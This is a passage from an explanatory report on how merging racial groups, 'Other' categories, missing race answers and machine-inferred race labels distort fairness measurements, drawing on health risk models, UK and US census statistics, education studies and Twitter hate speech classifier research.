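| Indian (Sutter), South Asian (Kaiser) | 0.85 | 0.761 | 1.08 |
| Vietnamese | 0.83 | 0.738 | 1.23 |

At Kaiser, the C-index varied by 0.016 across the three coarse groups and by 0.068 across the Asian groups, which fits what Movva and colleagues found. At Sutter, Black patients had a C-index of 0.77, so the range across the coarse groups with a known race was 0.06, about the same as across the Asian groups. Merging the Hispanic groups at Sutter hid much less variation, since their values ranged only from 0.80 to 0.82, although half of the Hispanic patients were in a catch-all "other Hispanic" group.

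The range between Asian groups was almost the same in both studies, but the two teams described it differently. Yan and colleagues concluded that there were only "small differences in model performance" within the Asian and Hispanic categories, while Au and colleagues called for prediction models tailored to separate groups.

The ranking of the Asian groups by C-index did not replicate. Vietnamese patients ranked lowest at Kaiser but matched Chinese patients at Sutter, where only 69 Vietnamese patients developed cardiovascular disease. The 95% intervals for Vietnamese patients, 0.70 to 0.77 at Kaiser and 0.78 to 0.88 at Sutter, do not overlap, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. The studies also differed in how they identified disease and which patients they included.

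American statistics long combined Asians and Pacific Islanders, but in the Kaiser results the equations overpredicted disease by 18% for Asian members and underpredicted it by 14% for Pacific Islanders. If the two groups were merged, the ratio of predicted to observed disease would be about 1.15, weighted by the number of people in each group who developed disease. A reader would conclude that the equations overstate risk for everyone in the category, even though Pacific Islanders had the highest disease rate of the three coarse groups after adjustment for age and sex.

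### Merging for training but not for evaluation

An analyst can also merge groups while training a model and still evaluate it on each group separately. Wang, Ramaswamy and Russakovsky (2022), in *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning*, tested whether this makes the model fairer. They trained models on 2018 census survey data for California to predict whether a person has a high income and whether their journey to work takes more than 20 minutes. The data included White people, Black people, and every Asian or Pacific Islander group with at least 300 members, including at least 30 with a positive label and 30 with a negative one.

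Wang and colleagues trained an ordinary neural network and five algorithms designed to reduce disparities. Each was trained on the same people under three sets of racial labels: one merged "Asian Pacific Islander" group, two groups (Asian, and Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander), or more than ten granular groups such as Hmong, Cambodian and Japanese. They always measured the difference between the highest and lowest true positive rates among the granular groups. They estimated each rate by averaging the probabilities that the model gave to actual positives, rather than counting how many it flagged. This makes the estimates less noisy, which matters because a group with the minimum 30 positives would have only about nine in the test data.

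Training on the granular labels did not always produce the smallest gap between the granular groups. For travel time, the smallest gap was 0.03, from an algorithm trained with two groups. For other combinations of task and algorithm, the granular labels worked best.

Wang and colleagues suggest two reasons. A model that treats a small group separately may learn accidental patterns from the group's few records (overfitting). And if two groups resemble each other on a task, a model can learn about the smaller one from the larger. Merging then helps the small group, but it harms a group whose members follow a different pattern. Whether merging helps overall depends on the task and on how the algorithm uses the labels. An algorithm that only adjusts a finished model's decision threshold for each group learns just one or two numbers per group, so it is less likely to overfit and can usually handle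 more groups.

### Three ways to treat "Other"

In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues compared three ways of treating people whose recorded race was "Other": keeping them as a separate group, ignoring them during training, or reassigning each person to the racial group of the most similar person in the data. They measured similarity by the straight-line distance between two people's recorded characteristics. The tasks were predicting income and employment. They measured accuracy for the people in "Other" as the average probability that the model gave to the correct answer.

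For employment, keeping "Other" separate was often the most accurate option. For income, no single treatment was best for every algorithm, and reassignment beat separation for two of them. Two other algorithms could not make predictions for a group missing from the training data, so ignoring "Other" was not an option for them.

The researchers had reason to expect that keeping groups separate would work better, because earlier work had found that nearly everyone who chose "Other" in the 2000 census was Hispanic. If "Other" is largely one group, a model can learn something specific about it. Separation seems to have helped with employment but not consistently with income. The results for reassignment may also depend on the similarity measure. Wang and colleagues warn against moving people into groups they do not identify with, regardless of the effect on accuracy.

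They advise using both knowledge of the groups and experiments to choose training labels, but evaluating at the finest level available and showing the uncertainty with error bars. Good reasons for merging groups in training therefore don't justify merging them in the published results.

### Official statistics in the United Kingdom

The UK government has examined the same question for ordinary statistics, without any prediction model. The Race Disparity Unit's *Ethnicity data* (2020) compared the 18 ethnic groups of the 2011 census for England and Wales with the five broad groups into which official reports usually merge them. The table gives the lowest and highest values inside four of those five:

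| Measure | Asian | Black | Mixed | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pupils with strong passes in English and maths at 16 | 41–76% | 27–43% | 31–56% | 6–55% |
| Households that own their home | 39–74% | 20–40% | 32–70% | 30–68% |
| People unemployed or who have never worked | 7–25% | 9–15% | 8–13% | 5–31% |
| Children aged 4 to 5 who are overweight | 14–21% | 25–31% | 16–28% | 21–24% |

In the first row, the Asian range runs from Pakistani pupils to Chinese pupils. Broad groups can still be informative, as in the last row, where every Asian group had a lower share of overweight children than every Black group.

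Merging a small group with a much larger one can hide almost all of the difference between them, as the White column shows. Among Gypsies and Irish Travellers, 31% were unemployed or had never worked, compared with 5% of White British people. Gypsies and Irish Travellers were about 0.1% of the White population, so including them raises the White figure by only about 0.03 percentage points.

Merging everyone outside the majority into one group loses even more detail. In 2019, 77.5% of White people of working age had jobs, compared with 66.2% of everyone else, a gap of 11.3 points. Within that merged group, the rate ranged from 56.1% for Pakistani and Bangladeshi people, already merged in the survey, to 75.7% for Indian people. The Race Disparity Unit decided not to write summary reports on the five broad groups and urged government departments to stop supplying two-group data.

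It also acknowledged that separate figures can be less reliable. In the national crime survey, the estimated share of people in the "Mixed White and Asian" group who had been victims of crime fell in a year from 28.6% (interval 17% to 40%) to 12.2% (interval 4% to 20%).

The government's later guidance, *Aggregating to improve ethnicity data quality* (2023), recommends against inventing new combinations of ethnic groups and explains how to combine years instead. In one year of crime survey data, 70.6% of people in the Mixed group and 74.4% of White people had confidence in their local police, and the difference was not significant. With three years combined, the figures were 69.6% and 76.0%, and the difference was significant. But combining years can hide a change over time. The share of Black respondents with confidence in their local police was 70.6% over seven years but 64.5% in the latest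 year, and the confidence intervals do not overlap.

Merging also loses information about test scores. Le, Angell and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging Data Aggregation Practices*, analysed physics tests taken by 16,810 American university students. At the end of the course, the estimate for a single Asian group differed from those for 19 separate Asian groups by an average of 4.0 percentage points, equivalent to four or five weeks of teaching. Their model pulls the estimates for small groups towards a common value, so noise is less likely to have exaggerated the differences.

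### Merging where it was least necessary

All these comparisons need a figure for each separate group that is reliable enough to compare with the merged figure, so they leave out the groups that analysts merge most often.

| Study | Minimum size for a separate group | Treatment of smaller groups |
|---|---|---|
| Movva and colleagues | None stated; the smallest had 250 patients | Not stated |
| Wang and colleagues | 300 people, with 30 positives and 30 negatives | Omitted |
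| Yan and colleagues | 200 patients | Merged into "other Asian" or "other Hispanic" |
| UK crime survey | 50 respondents | Withheld |

With groups smaller than these, the comparison soon becomes impossible. *Subgroup Validity in Machine Learning for Echocardiogram Data* (2025) reports a model's balanced accuracy by race. The 95% interval was 21 points wide for White patients and 67 to 100 points wide for the other groups, which was too imprecise to show whether there was a disparity.

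Large datasets show how much bias merging causes, but they don't show whether that bias is worth accepting to reduce the noise in a small group's figure. A researcher could test this by drawing small samples from large groups and checking whether the separate or the merged estimate is closer to the full group's figure. None of these studies did so, but the British exam results show what to expect. Suppose an analyst has results for 20 Pakistani pupils and wants to estimate the pass rate for all Pakistani pupils, which is 41.3%.

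| Estimate | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Pakistani pupils alone | 11 points |
| Merged with 20 Bangladeshi pupils (true rate 50.3%) | 9 points |
| Merged with 20 Chinese pupils (true rate 76.3%) | 19 points |

Merging helps slightly in one case and does serious harm in the other, although all three groups belong to the same official category. Samples of 20 pupils are too small to distinguish the two cases reliably, but the national figures are sufficient. Outside evidence of this kind is less reliable for judging a model's accuracy, as shown by the conflicting results for Vietnamese patients in two Californian health systems.

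## What "Other", "Don't know" and missing answers contain

A row labelled "Other" may combine people whom no listed category fits, people whose group the analyst considered too small, and people who never answered the question. Unlike with a merged group of Pakistani and Bangladeshi pupils, the analyst often does not know who is in this row. The analyst can look up the small groups in the original file and may learn more about people who chose "Other" from a write-in box, but a missing answer does not show which group a person belongs to.

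### Who is in "Some Other Race"

In the US census, the residual category, "Some Other Race", is overwhelmingly Hispanic. The Census Bureau counts both the people classified only in this category and everyone classified in it, alone or in combination with another race. The 2000 figures come from *Overview of Race and Hispanic Origin* (Grieco and Cassidy, 2001), and the 2020 figures come from *2020 Census Illuminates Racial and Ethnic Composition of the Country* (U.S. Census Bureau, 2021).

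| Census | "Some Other Race" | People | Hispanic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Alone | 15.4 million | 97.0% |
| 2000 | Alone or in combination | 18.5 million | 90.4% |
| 2020 | Alone | 27.9 million | 93.9% |
| 2020 | Alone or in combination | 49.9 million | 90.8% |

By the broader measure, the Hispanic share of the category hardly changed between 2000 and 2020. The 97% figure for 2000 and the 91% figure for 2020 measure different things, so they don't show that the share fell.

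Many people counted as "Some Other Race" never ticked that box. The Census Bureau puts any Hispanic origin that people give as their race, such as "Mexican", into this category. The 2020 form added a write-in space under "White", so someone who ticked only "White" and wrote "Mexican" beneath it counted as both White and "Some Other Race". The number of people counted as both rose by 17.6 million between 2010 and 2020. The Bureau thinks the changes in the category were largely due to the new question design and coding.

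What "Other" means in a fairness table therefore depends on how the analyst combines the race and ethnicity answers. If the table uses race alone, the "Other" row is in effect a Hispanic row, and a high error rate there applies to an identifiable group. If the Hispanic answer overrides race, 26.2 million of the 27.9 million people who were "Some Other Race" alone in 2020 move to the Hispanic row, leaving a mixed group of 1.7 million in "Other".

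The U.S. Census Bureau's *Over Half a Million People Self-Identified as Brazilian in 2020 Census* (2023) describes part of what the census category "Some Other Race" contains. The largest non-Hispanic origins in it, counting people who also gave another race, were Brazilian (524,000 people), Guyanese (206,000) and Cabo Verdean (113,000). The category also includes answers such as "Mixed" and "Biracial", because they don't indicate which races a person means. Its makeup varies by region. For example, two-thirds of the people who gave only Cabo Verdean as their race live in Massachusetts.

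The category will change again as agencies adopt the combined race and ethnicity question, so an analyst who compares "Other" before and after the change will be comparing different groups of people. Census Bureau research found that the combined question would reduce the share of Latinos who choose "Some other race", according to KCLU (2021). Some people should also move from "Some other race" to the new Middle Eastern or North African category. Newsday reports that almost 500,000 people who wrote in such an origin in 2020, over 16% of the total, identified as "some other race".

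### Sixty-one students in a category of 1,041

Van Dusen and Nissen (2021), in *How statistical model development can obscure inequities in STEM student outcomes*, reanalysed their earlier study of introductory physics courses at 31 American institutions. The outcome was each student's gain in percentage points between a physics concepts test at the start of the course and one at the end. Their "other" category combined students who selected "other", students who did not answer the race question, and 61 Alaska Native and American Indian students, whom they considered too few to analyse separately.

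The 61 Native students made up about 6% of the 1,041 students in the category. In one model, students in "other" gained 3.1 points less than White students with the same pretest score and gender, with a standard error of 0.65 points. That figure contains almost no information about the Native students. If they had gained 10 points less than everyone else in "other", including them would have lowered the category's average by 0.6 points, which is less than the standard error.

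The study could also have estimated the average gain for the 61 students separately. Gains had a standard deviation of about 19 points, so that average would have had a standard error of about 2.4 points. The study did report a separate estimate for the 126 Pacific Islanders, with a standard error of 1.9 points.

Van Dusen and Nissen explain that they made these choices to preserve statistical power. In later work they put respect for students' identities first and statistical guidance on group sizes second. They now give every group of at least 20 students its own variable and put only smaller groups into "other", which keeps those students in the analysis. Under that rule, the 61 would have had a separate estimate. They also stopped assigning each multiracial student only to whichever of the student's groups was smallest in the data. Their account of these changes does not mention students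 who skip the race question, although it made less sense to treat these students as a group than anyone else in the old category.

### Reading the write-in answers

An analyst can sometimes find out who is in "Other" from data already in the file. Krobath, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Nonrandom Missingness in Child Race and Ethnicity Records*, pooled eight American studies of children's health in which parents had reported the race and ethnicity of 7,530 children. They read the write-in answers without seeing which boxes the parents had ticked, and assigned each answer to a federal category where they could.

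Parents had put 281 children in "other race". After the researchers read the write-ins, only 118 of them remained there:

| New category | Children |
|---|---|
| Black | 88 |
| White | 33 |
| Hispanic | 18 |
| Multiracial | 15 |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 9 |
| Still "other race" | 118 |

Few of these children moved to the Hispanic category, unlike in the census. Six of the eight studies had asked about race and ethnicity in a single question, so most Hispanic parents had a category that fit. The largest identifiable group in this "Other" category was Black, with write-ins such as "Haitian" and "Cape Verdean". Many of the children who stayed in "other race" were Brazilian. The Census Bureau would have left the Cape Verdean children there too, since it codes that answer as "Some Other Race".

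A reasonable objection to this recoding is that it may override a parent's choice. Every form had a box for Black or African American, so a parent who ticked "other race" and wrote "Haitian" had left that box blank, perhaps deliberately. Krobath and colleagues say they did not mean to discount parents' original answers, and suggest that immigrant and US-born Black people may identify with the category differently. The recoding still seems worth doing for a fairness analysis, as long as the analyst keeps the original answers and checks whether the results depend on the change. A system that infers race from a photo, or a person who judges by appearance, may well treat a Haitian child as Black whatever box the parent ticked.

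### Why non-answers are rarely random

Statisticians call data "missing completely at random" when the chance that a value is missing has nothing to do with the person. If race is missing this way, dropping the blank records makes each group's rate less precise but doesn't bias it. Race data seldom meet that condition, because people's reasons for not answering are often connected with their race.

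One reason is that some forms ask about Hispanic origin and race in separate questions, as two of the studies that Krobath and colleagues pooled did. For 491 of the 735 Hispanic children in those two studies (67%), the parent had left the race question blank or chosen "other race". An analyst who used only the race column and dropped everyone without a listed race would lose these children. The 2020 census had the same problem on a smaller scale, mostly because of people classified as "Some Other Race". Only 8.1% of those who reported being Hispanic left the race question blank, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Race Reporting Among the Hispanic Population*.

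Race was missing for the 491 children, but their parents had already said that they were Hispanic. Analysts should therefore check the neighbouring columns before treating a record as unknown.

The evidence is weaker for people who leave everything blank. Across the eight studies, 557 of the 8,087 children (6.9%) had no information on race or ethnicity because the parent skipped the fields or never returned the form. Since these children's race is unknown, the data cannot show directly that some groups were more likely to be missing. Krobath and colleagues infer this from the pattern in the answers they have. They also propose, as a hypothesis for future research, that people would withhold fewer answers if forms used clearer and less stigmatizing language.

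Whether people state their race can also be related to the outcome. A job applicant who expects discrimination may decline to answer. If such applicants are right to expect it, the group's recorded members would be those who face less discrimination, and their selection rate would be higher than that of the whole group.

The wording of a non-answer gives some clue to its cause. "Declined" implies that someone asked and the person refused. "Unknown" may mean only that a clerk never asked. "Don't know" may come from a relative who filled in the form, or from someone who is unsure of their ancestry. An analyst who recodes all three as "missing" loses that clue.

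### An experiment with hidden labels

Tomar's *How Reliable are Fairness Audits with Unreliable Data?*, later retitled *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, tested how much missing demographic labels affect an audit's conclusions. It used American census survey data, in which every person's race and sex is recorded. The models predicted income, employment, public health insurance and whether a person had moved home. For each task, the audit compared ordinary training with four adjusted methods and recommended one. One of its four selection rules, for example, was to pick the method with the smallest equalized odds difference among those nearly as accurate as ordinary training.

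Tomar then hid some of the race and sex labels from the training methods, reran the audit and recorded whether the recommendation changed. In some scenarios the labels disappeared at random. In others, everyone outside the largest combination of race and sex was only a quarter as likely as the members of that combination to keep their label. The table shows how often the recommendation changed:

| Labels still visible | Hidden at random | Hidden mostly outside the largest group |
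|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20.1% | not tested |
| 50% | 29.5% | 36.5% |
| 20% | 38.2% | 43.2% |
| 10% | 42.2% | 44.6% |
| None | 60.2% | not applicable |

The recommendation changed in 37.3% of all 22,400 comparisons. But it changed in 53.8% when Tomar kept every label and changed only the random seed, the number that controls the random steps in the audit. Only the scenario with no labels exceeded that baseline, at 60.2%. This was an artefact, because without labels two of the adjusted methods become identical to ordinary training, and the audit chose between them alphabetically. If identical methods count as one, the figure falls to 43.7%.

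Tomar concludes that missing labels matter less than publishing a rate without a baseline. That is a fair warning about raw percentages, but the baseline is generous because changing the seed also changed which records the audit sampled, while the comparisons with hidden labels kept the records the same. Tomar acknowledges that some of the scenarios might exceed a baseline with a fixed sample. An audit that changes its recommendation in more than half of reruns is also a weak standard for reliability.

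The experiment does not show how missing labels affect the error rates measured for small groups. Tomar hid labels only from the training methods and calculated every group's error rates from the complete labels, which real analysts don't have at that stage. The audit also skipped groups with fewer than 25 test records, which on average removed 2.4 of the nine racial categories.

Tomar ends by listing nine things an audit should report, including the number of records with an unknown group and whether labels went missing at random or mainly from certain groups. New York City already requires the first in its hiring audits. The second is harder to report, because an analyst who doesn't know the groups of the people with missing labels can usually argue for an answer but not check it.

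### How far 30 unknown records can move a rate

An analyst can calculate the most that people of unknown race could change a group's rate without assuming anything about why their race is unknown. Suppose a tool flagged 20 of a small group's 50 known members, or 40%. Another 30 people, any of whom could belong to the group, answered "Don't know", and the tool flagged 12 of them.

Adding a flagged person to the group raises its rate, and adding an unflagged person lowers it. The rate is therefore lowest if all 18 unflagged people belong to the group and none of the flagged ones do, and highest in the reverse case:

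lowest: 20 / (50 + 18) = 29.4%

highest: (20 + 12) / (50 + 12) = 51.6%

These bounds are narrower than the ones for missing outcomes. If all 30 were known to belong to the group but the analyst didn't know which of them the tool had flagged, the rate could be anything from 20/80 (25%) to 50/80 (62.5%).

The 95% Wilson interval for 20 out of 50 runs from 28% to 54%, so sampling error and missing answers create about the same amount of uncertainty in this example. With ten times as many records in the same proportions, the Wilson interval shrinks to between 36% and 44%, but the bounds stay at 29% and 52% because the non-respondents' groups are still unknown.

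A published interval normally covers only sampling error. A simple way to also allow for uncertainty about who belongs to the group is to combine the lower end of the Wilson interval for 20 out of 68 with the upper end for 32 out of 62, which gives 20% to 64%. If the majority's rate were 25%, only the ordinary interval would indicate a disparity.

The extreme cases are unlikely, and outside information can rule many of them out. If the analyst had good evidence that no more than six of the 30 belonged to the group, the bounds would narrow to 36% and 46%. Without such a limit, bounds can be useless for a very small group. The children's health studies had 35 American Indian or Alaska Native children, 2,792 White children and 557 with no answer. Suppose 20% of each had some condition:

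| Group | Known members | Lowest possible rate | Highest possible rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 2,792 | 17% | 23% |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 35 | 1% | 81% |

The 557 blanks barely affect the White rate but leave the small group's rate almost unconstrained. Although only 7% of answers are missing, there are 16 non-answers for each known member of the small group, and that ratio determines how much the missing answers could change the group's rate.

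### Dropping, merging, separating or imputing

Analysts handle missing answers in four main ways, and Van Dusen and Nissen used three of them in one study. They dropped students who had not answered the gender question, merged those who had not answered the race question with "other", and filled in missing test scores with estimates (imputation).

To compare the treatments for race, suppose the invented data also include 1,000 people from the majority, 250 of whom the tool flagged, and 40 people who chose "Other", four of whom it flagged. Also suppose each of the 30 "Don't know" respondents has an 80% chance of being in the majority and a 20% chance of being in the small group.

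| Treatment | Small group | "Other" | "Don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop | 40% of 50 | 10% of 40 | not shown |
| Merge with "Other" | 40% of 50 | 23% of 70 | inside "Other" |
| Separate row | 40% of 50 | 10% of 40 | 40% of 30 |
| Impute the likeliest group | 40% of 50 | 10% of 40 | all moved to the majority |
| Impute by random draw | 40% of about 56 | 10% of 40 | divided between two groups |

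Dropping the 30 non-respondents does little harm if they are few compared with the smallest group and if whether people answered has nothing to do with race or the outcome. The analyst can check the first condition by counting, but can only partly check the second. A flag rate among the non-respondents far from everyone else's suggests that the second condition fails, but a similar rate is only weak evidence that it holds, because the non-respondents may be a mixture of people whose differences cancel out.

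Merging missing answers into "Other" is the hardest treatment to defend. It raises the apparent rate for "Other" from 10% to 23% and cuts the max–min gap from 30 points to 17, although the tool's treatment of each person hasn't changed. The merged row describes neither the people who chose "Other" nor the people who didn't answer. Its larger denominator also makes the rate look more reliable.

Giving "Don't know" a separate row keeps the information and does no harm, but the analyst should leave it out of the max–min gap because it is not a racial group. Otherwise the reported gap might be between White people and people of unknown race, some of whom may be White. "Other" belongs in the comparison when it is mostly one group, as in a table that uses only race from the census, but there is less reason to include it when it is a mixture.

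Imputation is the only one of the four meant to return people to their own groups. Assigning each person to their most likely group puts all 30 in the majority, although about six of them should belong to the small group. The smaller a group is, the less often it will be anyone's most likely group. Drawing each person's group at random, using the estimated probabilities, avoids this bias. Multiple imputation repeats the draw several times, analyses each version and adds the variation between versions to the standard error.

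The result still depends on how accurate the probabilities are. The random draws in the example don't use the flags, which amounts to assuming that the small group's non-respondents had the same 40% flag rate as the other non-respondents. If people who expected a flag were more likely to hide their race, the imputed rate would be too low and its interval would not reflect the error. Unlike filling in missing answers, reassigning people who answered "Other" overrides a choice, and it did not reliably improve accuracy in the experiments by Wang and colleagues.

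Imputed answers are also easy to mistake for real ones. In Grieco and Cassidy's report on the 2000 census, "reported" races include both those that people gave and, according to a footnote, those that the Census Bureau assigned during editing and imputation. If a data file doesn't mark which races were imputed, an analyst cannot calculate the bounds, because there is no way to tell which answers were missing.

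For most fairness analyses, the safest choice is to recover people's groups from write-ins and neighbouring columns where possible, report the remaining non-answers in their own row, and give bounds for any small group whose result might depend on those non-answers. Imputation is worth adding when there is good evidence about group membership, such as the same people's answers on an earlier form.

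## Hate speech studies on social media

In the children's health studies, 7% of the children had no recorded race, but on social media almost every record lacks it because platforms seldom ask users for their race. A researcher who wants to know whether a hate speech filter treats racial groups alike therefore has to rely on labels inferred by a program. The program chooses from a fixed list of groups, so anyone whose group isn't on the list is put in the wrong group or in none before the fairness analysis begins.

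The best-known studies of this kind date from 2019 and 2020 and used data from Twitter (now X). The classifiers they tested are old, but the way the studies formed racial groups still matters because later researchers reuse their data and labels.

### Why the tools recognised four groups

In *Using Noisy Self-Reports to Predict Twitter User Demographics*, Wood-Doughty, Xu and colleagues (2020) wanted to give researchers a practical tool for inferring race. To train it, they searched eight years of Twitter profile descriptions for ten words, such as "black", "latina" and "asian", and filtered out descriptions that used the words in another sense. They did not search for national origins such as "Colombian", for smaller groups such as Native Americans, or for people of two or more races.

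The researchers left out other racial groups because they could not check the results for those groups. The only survey in which Twitter users had reported their own race covered four groups: White, Black, Hispanic and Asian. Groups missing from one study's test data were therefore also missing from the tools that later researchers built.

Even the four groups were hard to tell apart. In the survey, 81% of the 3,572 users were White, so a program that labelled everyone White would be right 81% of the time. One model, trained on crowdworkers' labels, was right 83% of the time. It identified 95% of White users, 50% of Black users, 19% of Asian users and fewer than 1% of Hispanic users.

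The researchers also tested their models on a balanced set with equal numbers from each group. The best one, which read up to 200 of each user's tweets, was right for 53% of users. The table shows where it put them:

| True group | Labelled White | Labelled Black | Labelled Hispanic | Labelled Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 50% | 16% | 14% | 19% |
| Black | 13% | 67% | 7% | 12% |
| Hispanic | 31% | 16% | 26% | 27% |
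| Asian | 25% | 9% | 7% | 59% |

The model labelled more Hispanic users White or Asian than Hispanic. Half of the users it labelled Asian in the balanced set were Asian, but this share, the label's precision, falls when the group is less common. Asian users made up only 3.6% of the full survey. With the same error rates there, about 2% of all users would be correctly labelled Asian and another 19% wrongly labelled Asian, so precision would be about 10%. A small group's label can therefore be mostly wrong even when the tool recognises most of the group's members.

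### The Me Too hashtag

*Demographic Representation and Collective Storytelling in the Me Too Twitter Hashtag Activism* (Mueller, Wood-Doughty and colleagues, 2020) used 660,237 tweets from 256,650 users to examine which groups took part in the movement and what they discussed. The paper did not study hate speech, but it reported the error rates of its racial labels, which many studies do not.

The team inferred each user's race with two classifiers, one based on the user's recent tweets and the other on which popular accounts the user followed. If the two disagreed, the team labelled the user's race "unknown". This label differs from a "Don't know" answer because the users were never asked their race. The four racial groups in the results add up to about 167,000 users, so roughly a third of the users are missing from the racial comparison.

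Requiring agreement was meant to make the remaining labels trustworthy, and Mueller and colleagues say they are "reasonably sure that our label is correct" for the people of colour whom the method identifies. Their test on users who had reported their race supports confidence in the labels only for White users. In the table, recall is the share of a group's members who received the right label. The last column gives a rough correction, which multiplies the number of labelled users by the precision to estimate how many labels are right, then divides by the recall to account for members the method missed.

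| Group | Users labelled | Precision | Recall | Estimated true number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 99,601 | 93.3% | 87.3% | 106,000 |
| Black | 42,164 | 50.8% | 81.3% | 26,000 |
| Asian | 16,422 | 20.0% | 32.4% | 10,000 |
| Hispanic | 8,781 | 52.2% | 19.4% | 24,000 |

In the published count, almost twice as many Asian as Hispanic users took part. After the correction, fewer than half as many Asian as Hispanic users did. The corrected numbers are not reliable either, because precision changes with the mix of users and the Me Too users may have differed from the test users. But the error rates are large enough to reverse the order of the two smallest groups.

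The study also ranked the topics most distinctive of each group. Among both women and men, users labelled Asian had the most distinctive topic of any group, which was discussions of "rape culture". If the test results carried over to these users, four in five of them were not Asian. The finding describes accounts that two programs grouped together, so it may be weak evidence about Asian Americans.

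### Wrong labels act like an unplanned merger

When a labelling tool puts people from other groups under a small group's label, the measured rate becomes a weighted average of the groups' rates, as it does when an analyst merges groups on purpose. Suppose a moderation tool wrongly deletes 30% of acceptable posts by Asian users and 10% of everyone else's. If only 20 of every 100 acceptable posts labelled "Asian" are by Asian users, the measured rate for that label is 14%, and the gap appears to be about 4 points instead of 20.

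That calculation assumes that the labelling errors are unrelated to the tool's decisions. If they are related, the measured gap can also be too large. For instance, a program that infers race from slang may label a White user Black because of the same words that lead the moderation tool to delete the post.

Wastvedt, Snoke and colleagues (2024), in *De-Biasing the Bias*, worked out the size of the resulting error for common fairness metrics. Their example comes from health care, where analysts often use Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which combines a person's surname with the racial makeup of their neighbourhood to estimate the probability that they belong to each of six groups. The method has more categories than the Twitter tools, including Native American and multiracial people, but it still merges Asian Americans with Pacific Islanders.

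Wastvedt and colleagues prefer to keep these probabilities instead of assigning everyone to their likeliest group. A person with a 30% chance of being Hispanic then counts as 0.3 of a person in the Hispanic rate. For a false positive rate, the estimate is:

(sum of the probabilities for wrongly flagged negatives) / (sum of the probabilities for all actual negatives)

Even this estimate is biased if the probabilities are wrong on average among either flagged or unflagged people. The bias formula divides these errors by the group's share of the relevant records, so the same error biases the estimate for a small group much more. Suppose a tool wrongly deletes 1,000 of 10,000 acceptable posts, and its true false positive rate is 10% for every group. Suppose also that the probabilities for one group are half a percentage point too high on average among the deleted posts, which adds the equivalent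 of five posts to the group, and are right on average among the rest.

| Group's acceptable posts | Truly deleted | Estimated rate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 500 | 505 of 5,005 (10.1%) | 0.1 points |
| 200 | 20 | 25 of 205 (12.2%) | 2.2 points |

An analyst cannot measure the average errors without knowing people's true race. Wastvedt and colleagues therefore suggest trying a range of plausible errors and reporting the highest and lowest corrected rates. The gap between these rates will often be wide for a small group. A larger sample doesn't help, because the errors stay in the same proportion.

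### Five hate speech datasets and two kinds of English

Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) inferred race from language in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, a leading study of racial bias in hate speech detection. They trained a simple classifier on each of five sets of labelled tweets, ran all five on tweets from a separate collection of 59.2 million, and compared how often each one flagged tweets in different kinds of English.

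That collection came with a language model, which earlier researchers had built by matching tweet locations with neighbourhood census data. The model estimated how much of each tweet's language was typical of Black, White, Hispanic or Asian areas. Davidson and colleagues called a user's tweets "Black-aligned" if, on average, the model attributed at least 80% of the user's language to the Black category and no more than 10% to the Hispanic and Asian categories combined. They defined "White-aligned" tweets the same way. This gave them 1.1 million Black-aligned and 14.5 million White-aligned tweets.

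| Training data | Label | Black-aligned | White-aligned | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, labelled by its creators | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
| 2016, labelled by activists | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 |
| 2017, labelled by crowdworkers | Hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% | 2.6 |
| 2017, labelled by crowdworkers | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
| 2017, labelled by its creators | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |
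| 2018, labelled by crowdworkers | Hate speech | 11.1% | 6.1% | 1.8 |
| 2018, labelled by crowdworkers | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |

The one clear exception was a "racism" label, which the first classifier gave to 0.1% of Black-aligned and 0.3% of White-aligned tweets. Most of the racist examples in its training data were anti-Muslim, so the classifier was trained on few examples of other kinds of racism.

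These figures are selection rates. Nobody had checked which tweets were abusive, so the study could not calculate false positive rates, and part of the gap might reflect real differences in what people wrote. To test this, the researchers compared only tweets that contained the same offensive word. Most of the gaps narrowed, and some reversed. Among tweets containing the "-a" spelling of a racial slur, which Black speakers often use casually, the 2017 crowdworker classifier labelled 58% of Black-aligned and 65% of White-aligned tweets as hate speech. Among tweets containing a common sexist insult, the 2018 classifier labelled 7.4% of Black-aligned and 2.7% of White-aligned tweets as hate speech.

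The results are good evidence that classifiers trained on these data would flag Black-aligned English more often, but weaker evidence about Black people, because many African Americans do not write this way and some people who do are not African American. The labels are also partly circular, as Davidson and colleagues acknowledge, because the words that make a tweet look Black-aligned may be the same words a classifier has learned to flag.

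### The discarded Hispanic- and Asian-aligned users

Davidson and colleagues report results for two of the language model's four categories. They say they discarded users who mainly used Hispanic- or Asian-aligned language "due to space constraints". The two groups they kept account for 15.6 million of the 59.2 million tweets. The other 43.6 million came from the discarded users and from people whose language fitted no category well, but Davidson and colleagues do not report how many came from each.

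Lack of space is an unusual reason for omitting groups, since it has nothing to do with reliability. Even with 10,000 tweets, the standard error of the flag rate would have been at most half a percentage point, if the tweets were independent. Including the groups would not have changed how the classifiers were run, and would have added two columns to the table.

Omitting groups never widens a max–min gap, so the 10.8-point gap for the "offensive" label is a lower bound on the gap across all four groups. It is unknown whether Hispanic- or Asian-aligned users fell between the other two groups or outside them. The paper describes bias against other racial groups as likely but has no results for them.

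Including the missing groups would also have helped to explain the bias. If the classifiers had flagged Hispanic-aligned tweets as often as Black-aligned ones, they might have been reacting to any English that differed from White-aligned English. If they had flagged Hispanic-aligned tweets as rarely as White-aligned ones, the cause would more likely have been something specific to Black-aligned English. Comparing only two groups cannot distinguish between these explanations, which call for different changes to the training data.

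### Profile photos in five languages

Huang, Xing and colleagues (2020), in *Multilingual Twitter Corpus and Baselines for Evaluating Demographic Bias in Hate Speech*, tried to avoid the circularity by inferring race from users' profile photos instead of their tweets. They combined seven sets of labelled tweets in English, Italian, Polish, Portuguese and Spanish. They then ran the users' photos through Face++, a commercial face analysis program, and sorted its output into Asian, Black, Latino and White. For the experiments, they merged the first three groups into "non-White".

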